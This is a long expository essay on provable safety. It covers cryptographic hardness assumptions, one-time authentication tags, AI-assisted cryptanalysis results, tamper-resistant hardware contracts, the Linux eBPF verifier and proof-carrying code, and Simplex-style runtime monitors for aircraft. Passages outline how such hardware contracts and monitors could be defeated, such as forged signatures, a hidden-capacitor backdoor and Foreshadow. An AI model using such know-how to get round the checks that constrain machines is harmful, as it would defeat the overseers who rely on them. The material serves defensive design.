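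Simple functions are no easier to prove one-way. Omohundro pointed to a candidate by the computer scientist Oded Goldreich that computes each output bit from only a few input bits, using the same small rule every time. Inverting it resembles solving a random SAT formula. Researchers believe some versions are one-way, but they can't prove it.

### What a security proof establishes

Cryptographers instead prove statements of the form "anyone who can break this system can also solve that problem". Such a proof is called a reduction. Leslie Lamport's signature scheme from the 1970s has a particularly short proof of this kind.

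Suppose the control room wants to send the cart one signed word, either "go" or "stop". It picks two long random numbers, x_go and x_stop, and publishes f(x_go) and f(x_stop), where f is a one-way function. To sign "stop", it reveals x_stop. Anyone can apply f and compare the result with the published value. An attacker who has seen this signature and wants to forge "go" has to find a number that f maps to f(x_go).

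Now suppose some forger succeeds with probability ε after seeing one signature. Someone who wants a preimage of a value y can use the forger as a tool:

1. Flip a coin and publish y in place of either f(x_go) or f(x_stop). Generate the other value honestly.
2. Let the forger choose which word to have signed. Half the time the forger chooses the honest one, and the tool's user can supply that signature.
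3. The forger then forges the other word, and this forgery is a preimage of y.

So a forger with success probability ε yields an inverter with success probability ε/2. If nobody can invert f with probability above one in a trillion in a given time, nobody can forge a signature with probability above two in a trillion in about the same time. Signing a 256-bit message takes 256 pairs of numbers, and the factor of 2 grows to 512. Each set of numbers can sign only one message.

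The reduction is a complete proof, and a program could check it. It shows that breaking the signature is at least roughly as hard as inverting f, but not how hard inverting f is. It also doesn't cover an attacker who reads x_go from the control room's memory.

### Hardness as an axiom

Omohundro proposed adding the existence of one-way functions to the formal system as an extra axiom, making explicit an assumption cryptographers already rely on. A safety theorem then begins "if f is one-way". If the axiom is false, every guarantee that depends on it may fail, so he wanted as few unproved assumptions as possible. He also wanted designers to share standard assumptions, which many people can test in many settings.

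One-way functions are a good example because cryptographers have shown that they are enough for digital signatures and for encryption between people who already share a key. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly, seems to need stronger assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard. Omohundro called these stronger assumptions "much dicier".

The problem with this answer is that any statement can be adopted as an axiom. A company could add "our product never harms anyone" and prove its product safe in one line. The axiom about one-way functions has more support, because thousands of people have tried to invert the standard candidates and failed. But that support is the kind of evidence from experience that proof was supposed to replace. Omohundro would like a provable estimate of how likely such an assumption is to be true, but he conceded that the philosophical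 groundwork is missing. A mathematical statement is either true or false, so the probability could only describe what people know about it.

If read strictly, his rule about exposing the public to unproven systems would forbid online banking, because nobody can put an unconditional bound on the chance that a thief forges a signature. A workable version has to allow guarantees that depend on named, standard assumptions. Somebody then has to maintain the list of those assumptions and decide when to remove one.

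### A tag that no computer can forge

Omohundro's alternative is information-theoretic cryptography, whose proofs hold against attackers with unlimited computing power. He complained that it "languishes in a few academic conferences" while nearly everyone uses methods whose resistance to a powerful AI is unknown. He admitted it is less convenient.

A small example can protect the cart's radio messages. Suppose the control room sends the cart the position of the painted line as a number m, and an attacker with a transmitter wants the cart to accept a larger number. Both sides know a prime number p, which may be public, and share two secret numbers a and b, chosen at random from 0 to p − 1. The control room sends m together with the tag

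t = a·m + b mod p,

where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The cart calculates the tag itself and ignores the message if the two tags differ.

If p = 101, a = 17 and b = 42, the message 48 has the tag 50, because 17 × 48 + 42 = 858, which is 8 × 101 + 50. Suppose an attacker overhears both numbers and wants to send 58. For each possible a, exactly one b fits what he overheard, so all 101 values of a remain equally likely. The correct tag for 58 is 50 + 10a mod 101, which is different for every a, so any tag he sends is right for exactly one of the 101 possible keys. A faster computer does not help him, because the message and tag he overheard contain no information about a.

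In general, an attacker who replaces m and t with a different message m′ and a tag t′ succeeds only if t′ − t = a(m′ − m) mod p. Because p is prime and m′ differs from m, exactly one value of a satisfies this equation, so the attacker's chance of success is 1/p. For the prime p = 2^127 − 1, that is about 6 × 10^−39.

However, the key is safe for only one message. If the control room uses the same a and b for the message 60, whose tag is 52, the attacker can subtract one tag from the other to get 12a = 2 mod 101. Solving this gives a = 17, and the attacker can then forge a tag for any message. The control room can safely keep a if it uses a fresh b for every message, because each new b hides a completely. Each message then uses up 127 bits of key. With one message every 100 milliseconds, the cart needs about 14 megabytes of key per day, so a one-terabyte drive would last about 200 years.

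Storage is therefore practical for a cart that returns to the same warehouse every night. Distributing the keys is harder, because somebody has to deliver them secretly and both ends have to keep them secret. A thousand machines that all authenticate one another need 499,500 separate keys. Anyone who can check a tag can also create one, so a tag proves nothing to a third party. Perfect secrecy requires even more key material. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the key must be at least as long as the message.

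Much of the web already uses tags of this general kind. But browsers and servers generate the secret numbers from a short key with a cipher, so the tags' safety again depends on a problem being hard.

### Assumptions that failed

SHA-1 is an older hash function with a 160-bit digest. Designers relied on it to resist collisions, which are pairs of different messages with the same digest. An attacker with such a pair can ask someone to sign the harmless message and then attach the signature to the other one. Finding a collision by brute force should take about 2^80 attempts, far fewer than the 2^160 needed to find a message with a given digest, because any matching pair will do. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues described a theoretical shortcut, and in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two PDF files with the same digest after about 2^63 computations.

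Collision attacks broke SHA-1, but nobody has yet found a practical way to compute its preimages. Lamport's signature on a short message would have remained secure because it needs only a one-way function, while systems that signed SHA-1 digests became vulnerable to forgery. This supports Omohundro's advice to assume as little as possible. The US standards agency NIST still gave users until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1, 25 years after the theoretical collision attack.

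SIKE failed much faster. It was a method for agreeing on a secret key, intended to withstand quantum computers. It had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack in 2022. Their program recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. The attack relied on a theorem published in 1997.

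NIST was looking for new methods because a large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, which would break RSA and most other public-key cryptography in use. In August 2024, the month of Omohundro's comments, NIST published three post-quantum standards. ML-KEM establishes shared keys and ML-DSA creates signatures, and both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA creates signatures from hash functions alone and descends distantly from Lamport's scheme. Omohundro remarked that people still seemed quite worried about the new standards.

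### What AI has broken so far

In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) had five AI models attack 191 cryptographic schemes, most from NIST competitions. Three of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, which makes three of the models, but the results are hard to skew in those models' favor because a program runs each attack against fresh secrets. The models broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes that people already knew how to break. Among the other 142, they broke 14 at full strength. Ten of these breaks exploited programming errors in the published code, and two exploited vague specifications.

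Only two of the attacks exploited flaws in the design itself. SpoC, an encryption scheme for small devices, skips a scrambling step when the message is empty, and two models independently used this to recover the whole key with two queries. KINDI, a key-exchange scheme, leaves out a standard safety check because its designers thought they had proved it unnecessary. One lemma in the proof was false, and one of the models used this error to extract the key.

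Many of the failed attacks show why searches need time limits. In these attacks, the models launched general SAT or lattice solvers without a limit, and the solvers were still running when the budget ran out.

Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, reports a similar pattern. His AI agents found failures in eight published constructions, each in the layer built directly on the underlying assumption rather than in the assumption itself. One of these constructions was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Its sender could open it to reveal any message, even though the lattice problem behind it was as hard as before.

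These results support using machine-checked proofs. A proof checker would have rejected KINDI's false lemma, and a precise specification would have exposed some of the other gaps. But a proof checker could not have protected HAWK, because that attack was on the hard problem itself.

HAWK was a candidate for a further post-quantum signature standard, and its security depended on how hard it is to find a hidden transformation between two lattices. Two mathematicians had shown that an extra symmetry in the lattice would make this much easier, but they knew of none that affected HAWK. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found such a symmetry. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that the estimated work to break HAWK-256, a small version meant as a target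 for attackers, fell from 2^64 to 2^38 steps. Anthropic's program completes this attack in less than four hours on a 96-core server. For HAWK-512, one of the versions meant for real use, the estimate fell from 2^150 to 2^108 steps, which is still too many for a practical attack.

The Hacker News had found no independent reproduction of the attack by the end of July. But according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, HAWK's developers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement, because a repair would have made it too large or too slow to compete. The withdrawal is fairly strong evidence that they believed the result.

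The same model also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The best attacks take roughly 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. Anthropic estimates that the improvement makes the seven-round attack 200 to 800 times faster. An attacker would still need about 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under one key, so nobody can run the attack.

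Checking this result was harder than finding it. The model's work took days and cost about $100,000, while two researchers needed almost a month to convince themselves that the result was correct. Tegmark and Omohundro expect checking to be easier than finding, but the easy checking they describe requires a formal proof. The HAWK-256 attack was easier to check because anyone can test whether the recovered key produces valid signatures.

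On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, including a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack does not affect SLH-DSA. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that at the sizes NIST chose, the attack needs far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. It outperforms them only on much larger lattices. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* notes the panel's warning that improvements could change its assessment.

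By the end of 2026, AI had helped break one recent assumption and had found a new way to attack the lattice assumptions, but it had not weakened the standards in practice. The hash functions and ciphers in common use remained unbroken.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* quotes the panel's advice to continue the move to post-quantum methods, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and build systems in which engineers can replace a scheme quickly. Combining schemes works well for signatures. If a device requires both a lattice signature and a hash-based one, a forger has to break both. Using two signatures makes messages longer and requires more computation.

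Replacing a scheme is the closest thing cryptography has to a fallback path, but it can take years, whereas the cart has 20 milliseconds to start its fallback. US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems establish keys, and until the end of 2031 to replace the signature schemes. CyberScoop's *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (2026) reports that NIST is considering retiring older methods sooner. Even a quick replacement can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and can decrypt later.

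### Provable contracts

The hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose depends on cryptography throughout. They want every dangerous machine to obey a provable contract, a set of formal rules that secure hardware checks before the machine acts. For example, a drone might start its motors only after an onboard chip has verified an aviation authority's signature on the flight plan, and a DNA synthesiser might make only signed sequences.

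Sensors around the chip would monitor temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. If they detected tampering, the chip would erase its secret keys, a step called zeroisation. Tegmark and Omohundro write that a machine under such a contract would comply because a violation is "provably physically impossible". For the drone, this claim combines several separate guarantees.

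| Guarantee | What it depends on | Does it need a problem to be hard? |
|---|---|---|
| The motors start only if the chip accepts a signature | The chip's logic and its control of the motors | No |
| Only the authority can produce a signature that the chip accepts | The signature scheme | Yes |
| Nobody can swap the signed flight plan for another | The hash function, if the authority signs a digest | Yes |
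| Nobody can read the keys by opening the chip | The sensors and the speed of erasure | No, but it needs physical assumptions |
| Encrypted data stays unreadable after the chip erases the key | The cipher | Yes, for any ordinary cipher |

Engineers could prove the guarantee about the motors with existing methods, at least for the chip's digital logic. The guarantee about who can sign depends on assumptions under any design. Anyone can see the public key and the checking procedure, and signatures have a fixed maximum length, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one passes.

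This limits which attackers such hardware can be said to withstand. In the LessWrong thread, Omohundro wrote that the most secure infrastructure should be safe against any agent that obeys the laws of physics. A fast method for forging signatures, if one exists, breaks no law of physics, so an accurate theorem about the drone has to exclude attackers who have such a method.

Erasing the keys does not help against these attackers either. The authority's public key determines its private key, so someone who can solve the underlying problem can compute the private key without access to the drone. An attacker who has copied encrypted data from the chip's external memory can also keep trying to decrypt it after the chip has erased its key.

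The designers could replace the signatures with one-time tags. The authority and the drone would share a store of secret numbers, and no amount of computation would let anyone forge a flight permission without them. But the drone would then contain the numbers a thief needs to forge its permissions, whereas a drone that checks signatures needs to store only a public key. The design would no longer rely on an assumption about mathematics, but it would rely more on the tamper sensors.

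That looks like a poor trade at present. Tegmark and Omohundro list a provable model of tamper detection, ideally covering every physically possible attack, among the unsolved problems. They also describe an attack that adds a hidden capacitor to a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction charges the capacitor little by little until it opens a back door, and sensors that watch for intruders would have nothing to detect. An attacker doesn't always need to open the chip, either. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, as an existing step towards such hardware. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to read secret keys out of SGX with software alone.

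Hash-based signatures are probably the better compromise for a machine that needs only a few permissions a day. They keep the secret key off the drone, and their security depends on little more than a good hash function. The smallest SLH-DSA signature is 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA, but the extra size hardly matters for a flight plan.

The contracts also need a way to change when an assumption fails. Tegmark and Omohundro propose meta-contracts, rules for changing other contracts, for example by a vote. If the voters sign their votes with the scheme that has just failed, whoever broke it can forge their votes and rewrite the contract. Updates therefore need authentication that doesn't depend on the everyday scheme, such as one-time tags that the manufacturer stores in each drone before selling it.

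Even then, somebody has to know when an update is needed. The cart falls back when its timer runs out, which happens whether or not anyone is attacking. A broken signature scheme gives no comparable signal, because a forged permission passes the same check as a real one, and an attacker who has found a shortcut has a strong reason to keep it secret.

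## The Linux kernel's refusal of programs it cannot check

Linux applies a rule much like Omohundro's to eBPF programs, which are small pieces of code that run inside the kernel, for example to filter network packets or to record which programs open which files. The kernel is the core of the operating system and manages memory, files and network traffic for every other program, so an error inside it can crash the machine or expose everything on it. Hardware barriers keep ordinary programs out of the kernel's memory, but they do not protect it from eBPF programs. When someone loads an eBPF program, a part of the kernel called the verifier therefore tries to prove that the program will stay within the memory it may use and will always finish. If the verifier finds no proof, the kernel does not load the program.

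Refusal is an unusually good fallback path because the kernel was already working and can continue without the program. No machinery has to be brought to a safe stop. The user loses whatever the program would have done, which hardly matters for a tool that draws performance charts but may be a security problem for a firewall.

### How the verifier reaches its verdict

The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two steps in checking a program. The first examines only the program's control flow, looking for loops and unreachable instructions. The documentation describes a ban on all loops, but recent kernels accept a loop if the second step can follow it to its end.

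In the second step, the verifier goes through the program one instruction at a time without running it. The program's inputs are not known in advance, so for each register (a small storage slot in the processor), the verifier tracks the smallest and largest values the register could hold and which of its bits are certain to be 0 or 1. At a branch, it follows both paths and narrows the ranges to fit each one.

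Suppose a program uses i, a byte from a network packet, to index an array of 16 entries, numbered 0 to 15.

| Instruction | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|
| Read i from the packet | i is between 0 and 255 |
| If i is above 15, stop | On the path that continues, i is between 0 and 15 |
| Read entry i of the array | Every possible i is inside the array, so the read is safe |
| Stop | This path ends |

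The path where i is above 15 also ends safely, so the verifier accepts the program. Without the test in the second row, i could be 200, and the verifier would rightly reject the program.

Suppose the programmer adds a line that sets j to 15 − i and then reads entry i + j. This is always entry 15, so the program is still safe. But the verifier tracks only the range of each variable. Since i and j each lie between 0 and 15, it calculates that i + j may be as large as 30 and rejects the program. Range tracking has the same weakness in Omohundro's example of x − x, because ranges do not record that two numbers depend on each other.

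A compiler would probably simplify i + j before it reached the verifier. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a more realistic program that puts two stack traces (lists of the functions that a program is in the middle of executing) into an 800-byte buffer. If the first trace takes up u bytes, the program limits the second to the remaining 800 − u, so it can never write past byte 800. But the verifier calculates the second trace's starting position and its length separately, and each can be anything from 0 to 800 bytes, so by its calculation the trace might end at byte 1,600.

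Following every path can also take too long, since twenty independent branches in a row produce more than a million paths. To save work, the verifier drops a path that reaches a point already found safe for the same or wider ranges of values. It also has a fixed limit on how many instructions it will process. According to eBPF Docs, kernels up to version 5.2 limited a program to about 4,000 instructions and the verifier to 128,000 processed instructions, and both limits have since risen to one million. An instruction counts each time the verifier processes it, so a 1,000-instruction loop that repeats 1,000 times can reach the current limit.

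When the budget runs out, the verifier rejects the program. It treats "unknown" as "unsafe", as the cart's controller had to do when its search for collisions timed out. The budget is measured in instructions rather than seconds, so the verdict does not depend on the computer's speed.

### What refusals cost

Developers put a lot of effort into satisfying the verifier. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to get programs past it, and in every case the original program was already safe. The developers of another project, which speeds up a widely used data cache, had to split their code into seven programs that pass control to one another.

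Whether the verifier accepts a program can also depend on things that have little to do with safety. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives a correct two-line program that the verifier rejects if the compiler translates it without optimisation. The error message identifies the instruction where the proof failed, but the program may have lost the necessary information much earlier, and the developer has to work out where. Alden (2025) reports in *In search of a stable BPF verifier* that new kernels sometimes break existing programs too, so an update can disable a firewall that nobody has changed.

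The kernel offers eBPF programs helper functions, which are ready-made pieces of kernel code that they can call. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that developers increasingly use helpers to get around the verifier's limits, and so also get around its guarantees. The verifier checks the values that a program passes to a helper but not the helper's own code, so every helper has to be trusted. If a strict checker rejects too much useful work, people may move that work into code it does not cover, which is a serious objection to "no proof, no execution" as a complete policy.

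### Why some refusals are unavoidable

Better engineering could prevent many of these refusals, but not all. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for any property that depends only on what a program computes, if some programs have the property and others lack it.

The theorem covers what a program computes, so it does not directly apply to reading outside an array, which is something a program does while it runs. The same reasoning still works. Any program P that only calculates can be extended with a final instruction that reads entry 1,000 of a 16-entry array. The extended program is safe exactly if P never stops, so a checker that could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones would solve the halting problem.

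So no checker can accept only safe programs, accept every safe program and always give an answer. If the kernel's checker accepted unsafe programs, the kernel would lose its protection, and if the checker didn't always give an answer, the kernel could hang while loading a program. The checker therefore rejects some safe programs.

This argument assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. With fixed limits on both, a checker could in principle try every input, but trying every value of a single 64-bit register at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

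Methods that avoid trying every value still face the SAT problem. A programmer can write a short program that reads a true or false value for each variable of a formula, tests every clause, and reads outside the array only if all the clauses hold. This program is safe exactly if the formula has no solution. With 110 input bits, it could test the formula about 11 pigeons in 10 holes. A person can easily see that this program is safe, but the verifier would almost certainly reject it. If P differs from NP, no sound checker that runs in polynomial time can accept every safe program of this kind. With a larger budget, the verifier would wrongly reject fewer safe programs, but it would still reject some.

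### Does every safe program have a proof?

If Omohundro's argument from Gödel's completeness theorem is right, every wrongly refused program could eventually get in once somebody found the proof.

The theorem guarantees less than that, because it requires a statement to be true in every model of the axioms, meaning every mathematical world in which they hold. Suppose the only axioms about the second stack trace are the verifier's two ranges. In one model of these axioms, the trace starts at byte 800 and is 800 bytes long. No run of the real program produces this combination, but the axioms allow it, so the program cannot be proved safe from them. Adding the axiom that the length is 800 − u excludes this model and makes a proof possible. An engineer can add this axiom because it describes what the code does.

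Even a complete description of the code is not enough to prove some programs safe. Consider a program that searches every possible proof from the axioms its engineers use and reads outside its array if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists and the program is safe. But proving the program safe from those axioms would also prove that they are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that covers basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The engineers could adopt stronger axioms, but someone could then write the same kind of program for those.

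This does not contradict the completeness theorem. The axioms also have models that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number, and in some of these models the search succeeds after such a number of steps, which no real computer will ever reach. The program is safe in our world but not in every model, so the completeness theorem does not guarantee a proof of its safety.

But if a time limit stops the program's search after a million steps, a record of those steps proves that the program never reads outside the array. Omohundro's claim therefore holds for the time-limited systems he tells engineers to build, even without Gödel's theorem.

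If the limit were 2^100 steps, however, the record would not fit on all the disks in the world. Some long computations have short proofs, like the induction for the warehouse cart, but a kernel can accept such a proof only if someone can supply it.

### Letting the supplier find the proof

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed moving the search for a proof out of the kernel. In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the kernel publishes its safety rules, and the supplier of a program includes a proof that the program obeys them. The kernel only has to check the proof. Necula and Lee tried this on network packet filtering, the original purpose of BPF, the ancestor of eBPF.

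The kernel's check does not depend on who wrote the program, so it does not rely on digital signatures or on any mathematical problem remaining hard to solve. If someone alters the program before it reaches the kernel, either the proof is no longer valid for it or the altered program still obeys the rules.

This idea has been slow to reach Linux. A 2021 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference proposed freezing the kernel's verifier and having applications supply machine-checkable proofs. Cai and colleagues write that ExoBPF, an earlier project of this kind, ended after its proofs turned out to be very large.

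Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, took a more modest approach. His system, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), keeps the existing verifier and asks for a proof only where the verifier gets stuck:

1. The verifier goes back over the instructions that led to the failed check and records exactly what they compute, as a formula instead of a range.
2. It adds the condition that the program breaks the safety rule. The combined formula has a solution only if some input leads to a violation on this path.
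3. It sends the formula to an ordinary program outside the kernel, where a solver tries to prove that there is no solution.
4. The kernel checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the verifier continues from where it stopped.

For the two stack traces, the formula requires u to lie between 0 and 800 and u + (800 − u) to be greater than 800. The proof that this is impossible takes 33 steps and 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps only deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. In Sun's own example, the program computes a number that can only be 0 or −134, and would run a dangerous instruction only if the number were −136. The verifier's ranges do not exclude −136. The solver's proof that the program never reaches the instruction takes 715 steps and about 17 kilobytes.

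The kernel does not have to trust any of the solver's more than 500,000 lines of code. BCF's checker has about 5,000 lines and goes through each proof once. Sun reports that it can check an 8-megabyte proof in about three seconds. The checker refuses larger proofs, according to the patch summary on syzbot, a service that tests changes to the kernel, so some valid proofs are too long to use.

With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected, or 79%. Sun (2025) explained in *Re*, a reply to a maintainer, that the 512 came from a collection of 1,588 compiled files. Many were compiled from the same source code, and Sun removed those that did not make the verifier do a different analysis. When Cai and colleagues tried BCF on the whole collection, the kernel accepted 1,226 files, or 77%. These figures are good evidence that many refusals come from the verifier's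 imprecision, but they do not measure the share of all eBPF programs that it wrongly rejects.

Other researchers want to move more of the verification work to the program's supplier. In *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, programmers annotate their source code, a tool outside the kernel verifies it, and a small checker in the kernel confirms the result. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype in which the supplier provides an invariant for each loop. The checker does not have to follow every pass through the loop, because it can confirm that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it guarantees every memory access is safe.

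The prototype handles only some eBPF programs so far. Fink's group regards the safety policy as a central difficulty. The proof generator and the checker need the same exact specification of what every instruction and helper may do, and this specification has to change whenever the kernel does. With proof-carrying code, someone else finds the proof, but the kernel's developers still have to write the specification.

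### Errors in the checkers

All these guarantees depend on the verifier being correct, and it often has not been. Sun and Su, in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, describe it as complicated and error-prone. Its developers update it frequently, and new soundness bugs keep appearing despite years of testing. In a typical bug, the verifier calculates too narrow a range for a number. For example, it may calculate a maximum of 15 when the number can be 40, and so accept a program that reads outside its memory.

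Many Linux distributions now let only privileged users load most eBPF programs. This limits the possible attackers to people who already have considerable control over the machine, but it does not repair the proof.

The Agni project checks only the verifier's range calculations. It does this with SMT solvers, the same kind of tool that BCF uses on programs. According to Cai and colleagues, Agni translates the C code for these calculations into logical formulas, and the solvers then check whether the calculations are sound. The verifier's developers run Agni in their automatic tests, so it can catch new errors as the code changes. Sun and Su propose a further safeguard that protects the kernel while a program runs, in case the verifier was wrong to accept it.

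Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's 5,000-line proof checker, although a checker that small should be easier to get right than the verifier. The checker accepted some kinds of proof step without examining them, and some errors made it access memory incorrectly, though Sun's tests had found no memory errors. One rule was correct for ordinary whole numbers but ignored that numbers in a computer can wrap around. With 8-bit signed numbers, for example, 64 × 2 gives −128. A single false equation is enough to derive any conclusion, so the checker could accept a supposed proof of safety for an unsafe program. Cai and colleagues found this error by trying, and failing, to prove the rule correct.

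They replaced the checker with Keel, which has about 6,600 lines of C. They used the proof assistant Lean to prove that Keel accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution, and that it makes no memory errors. They also proved limits on its running time and memory use. Keel starts with a budget proportional to the size of its input and rejects the certificate if the budget runs out, so an attacker cannot hang the kernel with a short but difficult certificate. None of the 1,891 certificates in their tests exhausted the budget. Keel was also 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker.

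The part of the proof that connects the C code to its mathematical description has 52,398 lines, about eight for every line of C. Two AI systems, Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon, helped the team with the proofs and the checker itself. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to keep AI away from proof checkers, but Cai and colleagues argue that they do not need to trust the AI's work because Lean checks every proof.

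Keel's proof still has a substantial trusted base, which includes the C compiler, the program that prints the C code, and the team's descriptions of how arithmetic and the kernel's own functions behave. It also includes the original eBPF verifier, which generates the formula that Keel helps to refute. If the verifier generates the wrong formula, or accepts an unsafe program without requiring a proof, Keel cannot correct the mistake.

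Stopping an unsafe program that is already running is harder than refusing to load it. The program may hold a lock that other parts of the kernel are waiting for, and killing it could leave the lock held forever. LWN, a news site about Linux development, describes a set of changes by a developer named Deng that would record which resources each running program holds, so that the kernel could release them and end the program at any time. The changes do not yet include the watchdog that would decide when to end a program.

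## Aircraft with an untrusted controller and a proven fallback

The Linux kernel can reject a program and carry on as before, but an aircraft that rejects its controller's commands still has to fly. A second controller must take over while there is still enough height and speed to recover. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute designed the Simplex architecture for this in the 1990s. It has two controllers and a monitor. The advanced controller flies the aircraft well but is too complicated to verify. The baseline controller is less efficient but simple enough for engineers to prove it safe. The monitor leaves the advanced controller in charge but switches to the baseline controller before the aircraft reaches a state from which the baseline controller could not recover it.

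Sha later gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight-control software was new and sophisticated, while its backup used the control laws of the older 747. Those laws had been in service for many years, which is good evidence of their safety but not a proof.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that such monitors become more important as controllers come to use machine learning. Some fighter aircraft now have such controllers. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that the US Air Force has begun flights and autonomy tests with modified jets that AI agents can fly. Aviation also has a standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269, which ASTM International first published for drones in 2017 and widened to aircraft in general in 2021.

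### How early the monitor has to switch

An aircraft 10 metres above the ground and sinking at 100 metres per second has not crashed yet, but no controller can save it. Engineers therefore distinguish between admissible states, which violate no safety limit, and recoverable ones. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set as a set of admissible states that the aircraft never leaves once the baseline controller is in control. The monitor has to switch to the baseline controller while the aircraft is still inside this set.

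Suppose the baseline controller can pull up with an acceleration a of 40 m/s². An aircraft sinking at speed v then stops sinking after v/a seconds. Its average sink rate during that time is v/2, so it loses v²/(2a) in height. At 100 m/s, the pull-up takes 2.5 seconds and the aircraft loses 125 metres. Over flat ground, the recoverable set contains every state in which the height is more than v²/(2a).

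If the monitor takes half a second to decide, the aircraft descends another 50 metres in that time, so the monitor must start at a height of at least 175 metres. In general, a decision time of T seconds requires a starting height of at least vT + v²/(2a).

| Sink rate | Height needed with an instant decision | With half a second to decide | With two seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 31 m | 56 m | 131 m |
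| 100 m/s | 125 m | 175 m | 325 m |
| 200 m/s | 500 m | 600 m | 900 m |

As with the warehouse cart, a longer search reduces the usable space. The monitor must intervene at a higher altitude, so the aircraft can no longer use the airspace below that altitude.

The table slightly understates the height needed because it assumes that the sink rate stays constant during the decision. The advanced controller is still flying the aircraft then, and it may be faulty. If it pushes the nose down and increases the sink rate by 10 m/s² for half a second, the aircraft loses 51 metres and is then sinking at 105 m/s. The pull-up takes another 138 metres, so the monitor needs 189 metres instead of 175. Designers commonly allow for this by shrinking the recoverable set by a margin, which they calculate from the fastest possible change in the aircraft's state and the length of one control cycle.

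For a real aircraft, the recoverable set depends on bank angle, speed, weight and the shape of the ground, as well as height and sink rate. For example, an aircraft that is upside down has to roll upright before it can pull up. If the roll takes a second, the aircraft loses another 100 metres at the same sink rate. Calculating the recoverable set exactly is usually too difficult.

For some simple controllers, engineers use an ellipsoid instead. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the condition as xᵀPx < 1, where x lists how far each quantity is from its desired value and P is a matrix that the engineers compute in advance. The monitor can check this with a few multiplications. But an ellipsoid rarely fills the whole recoverable set, so the monitor will sometimes take over when the advanced controller is doing nothing dangerous.

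Other designs do more of the calculation in flight. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes monitors that predict one control cycle ahead and start a longer calculation only if the predicted state is outside the set of states known to be recoverable. These monitors interrupt the advanced controller less often, but the longer calculation may take more time than the aircraft has.

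The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the advanced controller. If it switched back as soon as the aircraft re-entered the safe region, the advanced controller might immediately steer it out again, and the two controllers could alternate many times a second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a dwell time, a period during which the baseline controller must stay in control so that the machine can settle.

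*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the safety guarantee holds only if the monitor and the safety controller execute correctly in every control cycle. The original Simplex design protects against faults in the advanced controller, but not against a fault that stops the computer it shares with the monitor and the safety controller.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16, or Auto GCAS, applies the same idea with the pilot as the untrusted controller. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a tight turn, or become disoriented and fly into the ground without noticing. The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014.

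The computer repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. The system takes over when the predicted path would clear the ground by no more than a set margin. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes the fallback as a predefined roll and pull. The jet rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. Subtracting gravity leaves an upward acceleration close to the 40 m/s² in the example.

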